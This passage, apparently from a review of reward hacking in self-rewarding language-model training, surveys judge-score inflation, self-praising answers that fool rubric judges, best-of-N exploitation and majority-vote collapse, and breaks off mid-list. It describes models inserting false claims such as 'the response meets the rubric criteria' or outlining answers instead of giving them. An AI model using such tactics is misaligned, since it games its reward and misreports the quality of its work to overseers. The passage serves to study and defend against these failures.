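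The fixed bonus does matter when the candidates come from different models. In the method that draws rejected answers from the original model, the current model scores those answers together with its own. If it gives a bonus to its new style, the old answers lose more often than they should, and nobody would notice because they are supposed to lose. A fixed bonus also does harm when the judge accepts every answer above some threshold, since it raises some wrong answers above that threshold.

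### Scores that rise as a model revises its own essay

A model can also inflate its scores of its own work without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The weights never changed, so any hacking had to come from the growing conversation.

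The researchers started from 23 essays by real applicants and used GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another. They hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays with the same rubric the judge used. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. They also had a copy of the model score every essay without the conversation history.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revisions much higher than the human raters did, and the human scores fell at the last revision while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores leveled off after one revision or fell later. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human raters did find that its later revisions improved.

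Pan and colleagues then varied how much history the author and the judge each received, either the last round or the last three.

| Author sees | Judge sees | Gap between the judge's scores and human scores (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1 round | Clear |
| 3 rounds | 3 rounds | Clear, and larger |
| 1 round | 3 rounds | Not statistically significant |
| 3 rounds | 1 round | Not statistically significant |

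The amount of history mattered less than whether the author and judge saw the same history. The researchers suggest that because the same model plays both roles, the two exploit the same misreadings of the rubric until they arrive at an essay that fools both.

The fresh copy's scores count against that explanation, because they stayed close to the human scores even though the copy had the same weights and rubric. If the essays alone had inflated GPT-3.5's scores, they should have inflated the fresh copy's too. Something in the conversation apparently raised the scores, perhaps the earlier feedback, which the author had visibly followed. But seeing the history can't be the whole cause, since a judge that saw three rounds showed no significant inflation when the author saw only one. With 23 essays in each setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap.

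Even without a full explanation, it makes sense to have the judge score each answer in a fresh context. Many self-rewarding loops already do this by giving the judge only the prompt, the answer and the scoring instruction, but when a model writes an answer and then its own grade, both are in the same context. A fresh context does not protect against a bias that training has put into the weights, such as the leniency learned from the meta-judge.

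### Answers that praise themselves

Rentschler and Roberts saw a policy insert assurances that its solution was correct. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, reports the same exploit in a very different task. The team trained a model to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal or a web page, would return after an agent's action. A language-model judge scored each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and realism. The model learned to write lines such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into the predicted output and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the prediction more accurate.

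The Qwen team made three changes:

- For some of the tasks, a program checks the output and gives an all-or-nothing reward that praise cannot affect.
- The judge's instructions separate content that must match exactly, such as the contents of a file, from content that need only be plausible, such as a timestamp. Praise earns nothing where an exact match is required.
- The program passes only the predicted output to the judge, so praise in the policy's reasoning never reaches it.

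The program's check has a fairly small influence on the reward. The judge's score runs from 5 to 25, the check gives 0 or 25, and the team combines the two at a ratio of 9 to 1. If the ratio is a simple weighting, praise that raises the score for each of the five qualities by one point adds 4.5 to the reward, while passing the check adds 2.5. The other two changes therefore probably matter a good deal.

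In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much false reward such claims can earn. They trained small models to answer science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion as met or not. Before reinforcement learning, one group of models learned to imitate complete answers by a larger teacher model that had seen the rubric. The other group wrote their own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

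After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of the first group's answers for claims that they were correct or met the rubric, compared with 1.7 percent of the second group's. One answer to a request for a derivation in statistical physics included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long, that it covered the full derivation and that "the response meets the rubric criteria." It got full marks, while an answer from the second group with actual formulas got 0.648.

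The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The first group's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second group's from 0.894 to 0.889. The second group's average could hardly change because only flagged answers were regraded, so the test doesn't show whether the stricter instructions would also lower the scores of honest answers.

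The large drop in the first group came almost entirely from the new instructions; a program that checked the quotations lowered the average only from 0.422 to 0.404. Qwen3-32B could therefore often tell whether an answer did what it claimed, but had not originally been instructed to check. A better prompt is an easy first remedy, although this test did not train a policy against the stricter prompt, and such a policy might find a way around it. The exploit also saturated the scores, with all eight of the first group's answers getting full rubric credit on 41.2 percent of the questions.

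The imitation stage may have started the habit. The teacher was told to maximize the rubric score, so some of its answers may have mixed real content with claims of compliance, even though it was also told not to mention the rubric. Reinforcement learning would then have amplified whatever the judge rewarded. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximize the score, a different exploit appeared, in which the policy outlined an answer instead of giving one. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote that one should "provide a quantitative example" and "discuss the performance implications", and it scored 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered that run's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

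Self-praise therefore also occurs without self-judging. Qwen3-32B stayed fixed and was separate from the policies it judged, although some of them came from the same Qwen family. Using a separate judge removes the bonus a model gives its own text, but that judge can still accept an answer's claims about itself as evidence.

### Moonshot's self-judging system

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used self-judging in a commercial model and wrote rules against some of these exploits. Its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters whose reward for math, code and other tasks with checkable results comes mostly from answer keys and programs. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compares pairs of its own answers against a set of rubrics and ranks them. A separate instance of K2 does the scoring, according to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to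 Write Better* (2025). Because K2 ranks only its own answers, a fixed bonus for its own style cancels out here too, but a preference for typical phrasing or confident claims would not cancel out.

Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it keeps updating the judge using K2's answers to checkable tasks. If two solutions to a math problem disagree and the answer key supports one, the judge can learn which it should have preferred. The loop therefore receives outside information throughout training. The judge's standards also change in step with the policy, which Moonshot presents as an advantage.

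The weak point is the step from checkable tasks to subjective ones. Moonshot writes that the grounding carries over, but gives no figures with that claim. Learning to spot a wrong integral may make a judge more careful in general, but that training gives no direct feedback on whether the judge overrates a padded essay.

Moonshot therefore also uses what it calls prescriptive rubrics, which aim to eliminate reward hacking. A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean sums them up as no initial praise and no justification. Initial praise usually compliments the user or the question, whereas justification tells the reader why the answer is good, so it counts as self-praise here. For tasks with detailed instructions, Moonshot adds a specific check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, which is nearly the same exploit that Wang, Shi and colleagues later measured. Moonshot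 can make some of the rubrics mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its own prior preferences, which the rubrics are supposed to restrain.

Rules of this kind also stop only the exploits someone has anticipated. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of judges from several model families to separate mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. Judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before training. The gains were concentrated in criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. A more accurate judge would not have fixed this, because the trained answers did contain what the rubric required. A ban on self-justification would not have helped either, since an answer can meet such criteria by adding material without commenting on its own quality.

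## Controlled experiments that check self-scores against correct answers

People can disagree about how good an essay is, so it is hard to prove that a model overrates its own essays. Two experiments largely avoid this problem by comparing a model's scores for its own work with an outside measure of correctness. Africa and Ting used the grade the model wrote as the reward, while Zhou used the model's verdicts only to decide which of its answers DPO would favor.

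### The same model under three kinds of reward

Africa and Ting trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three tasks: labeling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. The outside measure was whether the answer was correct for the first two tasks, and ROUGE for the summaries. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. They trained each model under three conditions.

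| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside measure |
| Honest | Yes | Outside measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Honest and Selfgrade use the same instructions and differ only in the source of the reward, so comparing them shows how that source affects the grades. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round the model wrote an answer and, except in the Control condition, a grade. REINFORCE then updated the model's weights, so the judge changed during training.

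The Honest condition works as a control even though its updates cover the text of the grade. The reward $r(y)$ depends only on the answer $y$, so averaged over the grades $g$ that the model might write, the push on the grade is

$$(r(y)-b)\sum_g p(g \mid x,y)\,\nabla \log p(g \mid x,y) = (r(y)-b)\,\nabla \sum_g p(g \mid x,y) = 0.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible grades sum to 1. Grades can still drift by chance, or because the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, but the reward does not favor high grades.

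On summaries, Llama's average self-grade under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its ROUGE score was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. The average grade exceeded the average outside score by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and about 0.55 under Honest.

More than half of the gap therefore existed without any reward for high grades. If the Honest runs had a ROUGE score near the Control runs' 0.20, their average grade was about 0.75. Using the grade as the reward would then have raised the grades by about 0.2 and lowered the ROUGE score by about 0.15.

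The 0.55 may not be overconfidence. A good summary can get a low ROUGE score because it uses different words from the reference, so a grade of 0.75 might be reasonable. The references are also weak. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), people rated summaries of articles from CNN/DailyMail, the dataset that Africa and Ting used. The reference summaries averaged 3.2 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.15 for those by the largest instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

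The fall in ROUGE is more informative than its level. On this dataset, Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between systems' scores on one version of ROUGE and their human ratings for relevance. When two language models' scores differed by more than 0.05, the higher-scoring model usually had better human ratings too. A fall of 0.15 therefore probably means the summaries got worse.

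Inflation was smaller on the other tasks. It was about 0.20 on film reviews under Selfgrade, and close to zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic under Honest. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is greater on ambiguous tasks because a guaranteed top grade is more attractive when the reward for honest work is uncertain.

A simpler explanation is that the easier tasks left less room for inflation. The gap cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, so a model that labels 80 percent of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks has a gap of 0.20. The film-review grades may have been as saturated as the summary grades. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, but it still got 75 percent of the answers right, so its gap could be at most 0.25. The self-grades may even have contributed to that accuracy, because right answers may have received higher grades than wrong ones before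 the grades saturated, which would have reinforced the right answers.

Llama's arithmetic accuracy rose near the end of training. In the discussion of *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a forum post about the study, the researchers said the rise was within wide error bands. They had not tried longer runs or much larger reasoning models. They also said they don't consider the problem a huge concern at present, because developers usually curate self-evaluated data before training on it.

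### An answer key that the judge never sees

Zhou's experiment is closer to ordinary self-rewarding training. It used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run had two rounds of DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, with 128 GSM8K questions per round. The judge scored each answer's correctness from 0 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted.

A separate program compares the policy's final number with the answer key on questions that the policy never trained on. Neither the policy nor the judge has access to the key, and it has no effect on the reward. In the main runs, this hidden-answer audit covered all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set.

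With Qwen3-4B, averaged over three random seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. The gap between pass rate and accuracy grew from just over 50 points to about 74, out of a possible 80 at that accuracy.

Zhou also ran a control in which the reward came from the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the inflation did not appear, so DPO alone does not explain it. But the small gain shows that the policy had little chance to improve in this setup, so the flat accuracy under the self-judge is only weak evidence that self-judging prevents learning.

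Larger models were not clearly safer. On a 128-question subset of the test set, also averaged over three seeds, Zhou found these results, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | False-positive rate before | Pass rate after | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.0, 15.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.5, 29.9 | 65.2 | 90.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0, 33.1 | 44.1 | 95.1 | 62.0 |
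| Qwen3-14B | 42.2, 39.1 | 60.8 | 92.2 | 53.1 |

The 8B judge had the lowest false-positive rate before training and the highest pass rate after training. To reach that pass rate, it must have accepted at least about 93 percent of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every correct one.

The paper's reproducibility notes list the same Qwen3 model as policy and judge but don't specify whether the judge received the policy's updates between rounds. Part of the rise in the pass rate may therefore come from the judge becoming more lenient. Zhou's tests with outside judges partly separate this effect from changes in the answers.

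### Other judges accept the same errors

Zhou had models that took no part in the training judge the Qwen3-4B policy's answers. Over the course of training, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48 to 57 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76 to 92 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Qwen3-14B accepted 77 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers. These judges' weights never changed, so the policy's wrong answers must have become more convincing. The share accepted by the self-judge rose more, from 65 to 89 percent on the smaller subset, perhaps because the policy had adapted to Qwen's particular preferences or because the judge itself had changed.

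After training, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted the policy's wrong answer on 255 questions where at least one of them had rejected its earlier answer. On 117 of those questions, all three had rejected the earlier answer.

A panel that accepted an answer only when all three of these judges did accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers on average over three seeds. In the seed with the lowest rate, it accepted 55 percent. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have accepted 47 percent, so most of the panel's failure in that seed came from each judge's own leniency, and the overlap in their errors added about 8 points.

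Overlap between the judges' errors mattered more on programming problems. Two Qwen judges and a Gemma judge accepted 45, 26 and 60 percent, respectively, of the wrong programs written by a small Qwen model that had not been trained against any judge. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, all three would have accepted about 7 percent of the wrong programs, but all three accepted 16 percent.

Judges share errors on other tasks too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the verdicts of nine models from seven families with the majority vote of 100 people per question. This is the study of nine judges that Gupta and Joshi cite. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth

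$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. In Kohli's main test $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 and any number of similar judges worth at most 2.6. In Zhou's experiment, the correlations on wrong math answers were between 0.29 and 0.38, so by the same formula the three judges were worth 1.7 to 1.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten open-weight judges at 3.5 and reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

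Zhou also trained the Qwen policy against the Llama judge instead of its own judgments. The final gap was 40 points, compared with about 74 in the main runs. Llama accepted fewer wrong answers to begin with, so this difference may overstate the benefit of using another family's judge. Llama's starting false-positive rate of 48 percent would allow a gap of up to 38 points before any training. We therefore can't tell from the final gap alone how much the policy learned to exploit this judge.

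When answers were rewarded only if all three judges accepted them, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56 percent of the wrong answers before this training and 85 percent after it, compared with 77 percent after the policy trained against only the policy's own judgments. Training against several judges at once may favor errors that judges in general accept, because an error that only one judge accepts gets no reward.

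### Making the judge commit to an answer first

When the judge was only told to solve the problem first and to reject the candidate if uncertain, its false-positive rate was still 71.9 percent.

Commit-first judging requires the judge to write its own answer, after the words "My answer:", before comparing it with the candidate's. The judge still sees the candidate answer while doing this, but the program accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. Suppose the correct answer is 18 and the candidate presents a neat derivation of 24. An ordinary judge may find the derivation convincing and accept it. If a commit-first judge writes 18, the program rejects the candidate.

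The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent, and the judge's own answer was correct on 97 percent of the questions. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, commit-first judging lowered the false-positive rate to 3.5 percent. Llama's acceptance rate had been only 8 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the gap grew to 91 points.

Zhou attributes the improvement to removing an anchor, because seeing a candidate answer had pulled the judge toward it. But commit-first judging also changes other things. The ordinary judge had to return only a structured record of at most 256 tokens, with the scores listed before the explanation. That left little room to solve the problem before scoring, regardless of its instructions. Commit-first judging also uses a matching rule, instead of the model, to make the final decision. A cleaner test of anchoring would let the judge write a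 full solution with the candidate in view and then give its own verdict.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had run something close to that test on GPT-4 in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They gave it pairs of answers to ten math questions, each in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct:

| Instruction | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 14 |
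| Solve the problem first, with the answers in view | 6 |
| Use a solution that GPT-4 wrote separately beforehand | 3 |

When GPT-4 solved the problem with the answers in view, it often made the same mistake as those answers, which is more direct evidence of anchoring. The difference between 6 and 3 failures is too small to show that hiding the answers helps further. Zhou found almost no difference between hiding the answers and leaving them visible. With the candidate answer hidden, the false-positive rate on the full test set was 1.2 percent before training and 1.0 percent after, and the judge accepted 97 percent of the correct answers.

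Zhou then used the version with the candidate hidden as the training reward. Over three seeds, the judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the audits. Hiding the candidate prevented the inflation, but accuracy again stayed about the same.

The model solved far more of the problems as judge than as policy, so the reward in this run was close to an answer key. In principle, training could have taught the policy to give the answers the model reached as judge. This may have required more than two rounds, since two rounds of training with the real answer key raised accuracy by only 3 points.

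### Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many answers and keeps one that a judge accepts, can exploit the judge's errors without any training. Zhou tested this on 120 recent programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself, and hidden tests determined whether each program worked.

With one program per problem, 27 percent of programs passed the tests, and the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher. When the judge selected from 16 programs per problem, the share that passed the tests rose only to 29 percent, while the difference grew to 59 points.

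The pass rate grows partly because a judge that accepts each wrong program with probability 0.45, independently of the others, will accept at least one out of 16 almost every time. This does not explain why the test results stayed flat. The judge accepted about 88 percent of working programs and 45 percent of faulty ones, so if the two were mixed in the same proportion on every problem, choosing at random among the accepted programs would raise the success rate from 27 to about 42 percent. The model may instead have solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, which would leave few problems where the judge's choice mattered. Or the judge's errors may have been concentrated on the problems that had both working and faulty programs to choose from.

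The wording of the instruction also had a large effect. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the same programs under a strict instruction, the pass rate it gave after selection was 11 points below the share that passed the tests. Under a more lenient instruction, it was 72 points above. The gap between a judge's scores and the test results therefore depends on both the model and its prompt.

Commit-first judging helped less with programs, which can't be compared by a simple rule as numbers can. The judge wrote a sketch of its own algorithm before scoring the candidate. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, this cut the gap after selection from 38 to 23 points. With Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the gap from 59 to 64 points because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. Requiring a complete, runnable solution instead of a sketch gave similar results.

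Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, also found that a judge needs to be good at the task to benefit from its own answers. They tested 11 models, each judging other models' answers with its own earlier answer as a reference. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, this improved on ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly. They expect the threshold to differ on other tasks and warn that a judge with a wrong reference may reject a correct answer.

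Zhou also saw inflation in competition math. The gap reached 35 points when Ministral 3 8B judged its own answers to 30 problems and selected from 16 attempts at each. This result is less reliable because the program could not extract a final answer from about a third of the attempts.

### Five runs that differed only in their random seed

To test a policy from another family, Zhou repeated the GSM8K loop with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. Five runs used the same settings but different random seeds. The audits covered 256 questions each, with these results in percent:

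| Seed | Pass rate before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2, 81.3 | 24.2, 23.4 |
| 1 | 65.6, 86.3 | 24.2, 23.4 |
| 2 | 65.2, 59.8 | 24.2, 23.0 |
| 3 | 65.2, 81.6 | 24.2, 25.4 |
| 4 | 65.2, 64.1 | 24.2, 24.2 |

Self-scores inflated in three of the five runs, where the false-positive rate rose from 54 percent to between 75 and 82 percent. Answers in those runs also got longer, and 40 to 44 percent of them hit the length limit, up from 14 percent. In the other two runs, the false-positive rate did not rise, and at most 23 percent of answers hit the limit.

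An outside judge, Qwen3-4B, confirmed the split between runs. It accepted 35 percent of the wrong answers before training, 62 and 64 percent after two of the runs with inflated scores, and 31 percent after one of the others. A team that tried only one seed could easily have concluded that this setup was safe.

Zhou also tried a reward based on independent solving, which prevented the inflation in all three runs that used it. These runs support checking answers against an independent solution, but the solver was Qwen3-4B, so they do not show that Gemma could have supplied that solution itself.

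### How much depends on low accuracy

Zhou's main result depends on a policy that gets most questions wrong because the answer format suppresses its reasoning. When Zhou let the policy reason step by step, the gap shrank to about 9 points.

That makes the damage much smaller on grade-school math, but when most answers are correct, a small gap is weak evidence that the judge is sound.

Accuracy can also be low without such a restriction. The small Qwen model in the programming test could reason at length but still failed on most problems. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained policies against separate judges that could see a reference answer, and the policies exploited those judges only on hard prompts. Commit-first judging is also least likely to help a model that judges itself when the problems are hard.

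## Training on agreement or confidence instead of written judgments

A model can also reward itself without writing a judgment. It can sample several answers to a question and reward those that match the most common one, or it can reward answers whose words it was confident about.

Suppose the policy samples $G$ solutions $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to a question, and these end in the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_G$. If $\hat a$ is the most frequent of them, the majority-vote reward is

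$$r_{\text{vote}}(y_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Confidence rewards come in several versions. A simple one is the average log-probability of the $T$ tokens in a solution:

$$r_{\text{conf}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This reward is similar to the one Fu and colleagues analyzed and has the same weakness, because a model can be confident but wrong.

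The vote has that weakness too. Suppose the correct answer is 18, and of eight solutions, four end in 24, three in 18 and one in 20. The four that end in 24 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The group average is 0.5, so training makes 24 more likely and 18 less likely, and 24 will probably win the next vote by more. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1. On this question, agreement would rise from 50 to 100 percent while accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to zero.

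For a question with two possible answers and three samples, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives the average push on the log-odds of the correct answer as

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the current probability of that answer. At $p = 0.6$ the push is 0.048, and at $p = 0.4$ it is −0.048. Voting is therefore a form of sharpening, and on complex reasoning tasks it often strengthens the wrong answer, according to Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, who found that correct solutions are frequently in the minority.

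### How far the results apply to written judges

A majority vote changes along with the policy, as a live judge does. Experiments with votes can therefore show what happens when a policy trains for a long time on a reward that changes with it.

But voting counts answers without evaluating the solutions behind them. Padding or self-praise can't win a wrong answer more votes, so these experiments don't show whether such tactics would persuade a judge. Voting also can't reject a popular answer because of a mistake in its solution, as a good judge can. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* explicitly excludes self-rewarding methods like that of Yuan and colleagues from its analysis.

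In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained with both kinds of reward in the same setup, using GRPO. They classify their written judge as a form of self-reward. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model and training questions | Before training | Majority vote | Written judge | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition math | 25.7 | 33.0 | 13.4 | 38.9 |
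| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed math | 13.5 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 41.5 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 30.7 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general questions | 48.7 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 56.4 |

The written judge did worse than the vote every time, and twice it left the model worse than before training. These were small models, which may be poor judges of math. The judge preserved variety better on arithmetic, where Llama 3.2 3B got at least one of 16 attempts right on 80.2 percent of the problems before training, 77.3 percent after training with the judge, and 54.4 percent after training with the vote. On competition math, though, the judge reduced the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts far more than the vote did.

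Tan and colleagues also measured how closely each reward matched the policy's own preferences. The judge's rewards matched them less closely overall, but could still match them closely on wrong answers, where a close match does the most harm.

### Early gains, then the same answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues studied how long majority voting can keep improving a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems, with 32 samples per question, and tested it on separate competition problems.

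On a set of 12,000 fairly easy problems, accuracy rose about as much as it did with an answer key. On old problems from the AIME, an American competition, voting matched or beat the answer key over ten passes through the data. On DAPO, a harder set, accuracy rose at first and then suddenly collapsed, while the run with the answer key kept improving. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every question, amid incoherent text, so its answers always agreed with each other. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model, also stayed stable on the easier set and collapsed on DAPO.

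The researchers tried three remedies. One was to stop training early, at the step where accuracy peaked on a labeled sample of 1 percent of DAPO. This worked well because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets.

Another approach was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the starting model's accuracy or, without any labels, by the size of the majority among its answers. The model didn't collapse in three passes, and it did about as well as a model trained on all of DAPO with the answer key. But the agreement reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to learn from, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might still lead to collapse.

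The third remedy fixed the labels in advance. The program took one majority vote over the starting model's answers to each question and stored the winners as the answer key. Training became much more stable and reached accuracy comparable to that of the live vote. Always answering 1 no longer earns a perfect reward, because it earns nothing on questions with a different stored label. However, the stored labels are wrong wherever the starting model's majority was wrong, and the policy learns those errors.

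### Why one answer spreads

The push toward the majority explains why 24 beats 18 on one question, but not why a model ends up answering 1 to unrelated questions. Ding's explanation is that the questions share parameters. In a simplified model with two possible answers, call them A and B, the log-odds of A on question $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only question $i$, while $v$ shifts every question. The strength of that shared effect is $\lambda$. Suppose half the questions lean toward A and half toward B, and chance moves $v$ slightly toward A. As long as the model is undecided, votes push the A questions harder toward A and the B questions less hard toward B. The net push moves $v$ further toward A, and the shift grows.

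Meanwhile, each question is settling on its own majority answer, and once the model gives that answer more than about 79 percent, the shared shift stops growing. With more questions, each $u_i$ gets a smaller share of the updates and settles more slowly, but $v$ collects a signal from all of them. Collapse therefore becomes likely above a critical number of questions,

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]},$$

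where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance shift, $F(a)$ is the push on a question whose preferred answer starts with log-odds $a$, and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096. With invented values of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and a model that starts by giving its preferred answers 62 percent, $N_c$ is about 900. If the model starts at 73 percent, $N_c$ is about 8,000.

This fits several results. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that runs on 128 problems or fewer were stable, while runs on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. When Shafayat and colleagues trained directly on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but the answers differed between problems and accuracy stayed high. The theory also suggests that easy questions are safer because the model starts out more confident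 about them.

Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But forecasts based on the network's initial state matched the outcome no more often than a forecast that every run would collapse, so a developer can't use the formula to determine how many questions are safe.

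The choice of model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized in math, improved with majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps.

### Paying for rare answers

A more direct way to prevent collapse is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how large this reward must be. They studied a bonus of $-c\log(N_a/G)$ for an answer that appears $N_a$ times among $G$ samples, where $c$ sets the bonus's strength.

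Near collapse, a typical group with any disagreement has $G-1$ identical answers and one different one. The majority answers earn 1 plus a small bonus, and the lone answer earns only its larger bonus. The lone answer comes out ahead when

$$c\,\log(G-1) > 1.$$

With eight samples, $c$ must exceed about 0.51.

That assumes the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. In a group split seven to one, the standard deviation of the votes is only about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples the majority's advantage. A bonus added afterward isn't scaled up, so $c$ must be about 1.55 to reverse the collapse. A model that hasn't yet collapsed needs only about 1.38. Between these two values, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

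Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 math problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, by step 200 one answer made up at least 95 percent of the samples on 66 to 79 percent of the problems they tracked. With a bonus of $c = 0.6$ added before the division, this happened on at most 2 percent of the problems. With the same bonus added after the division, it happened on 62 to 77 percent.

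Preventing collapse did not make the typical answer better:

| Measure | With the bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is correct | 36.5% | 48.1% |
| At least one of 32 answers is correct | 71.0% | 56.1% |
| The answer that a separate reward model picks from 32 is correct | 56.9% | 52.6% |

Before training, a single answer was correct 35.4 percent of the time, so most of the benefit of voting disappeared with the bonus. When the reward model chose among the untrained model's answers, its choice was correct 60.3 percent of the time, more often than after either kind of training.

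Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in a model of a single question, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order. If 24 starts ahead of 18, it stays ahead. The bonus can keep 18 among the samples, but selecting it requires information from another source.

### The self-confirming loop and a vote between copies

Tan and colleagues call it a *self-confirming loop* when a model rewards its confident mistakes and becomes more confident in them. A softer vote can weaken this loop by giving each answer a reward equal to the share of samples that agree with it. In the earlier example, 24 gets 0.5, 18 gets 0.375 and 20 gets 0.125. The average over the eight samples is 0.41, so 18 falls only 0.03 below average, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary vote. But 24 is still the only answer above average, and the soft vote on its own did slightly worse than the ordinary vote on arithmetic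 and clearly worse on competition math.

One experiment tested which reward errors do the most harm by using majority voting to reward answers to arithmetic problems, then correcting some of the rewards with the true answers. Final accuracy was 57.6 percent with no corrections. Restoring every reward that a correct answer had missed raised it to 74.8 percent. Correcting just 30 percent of the rewards for wrong answers had about the same effect, raising it to 75.4 percent, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0 percent.

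Part of that difference arises because, when the majority is wrong, at least as many wrong answers are rewarded as correct answers go unrewarded, as with the four 24s and three 18s. A separate test supports their conclusion better, because it held the total amount of error constant and rewarding wrong answers still did more damage than failing to reward correct ones.

Their remedy trains two or more copies of the model together. The copies start out identical but train on different questions, so they begin to make different mistakes. Each round works as follows:

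1. Every copy samples solutions to the question, and the program averages the copies' answer frequencies to find the joint winner.
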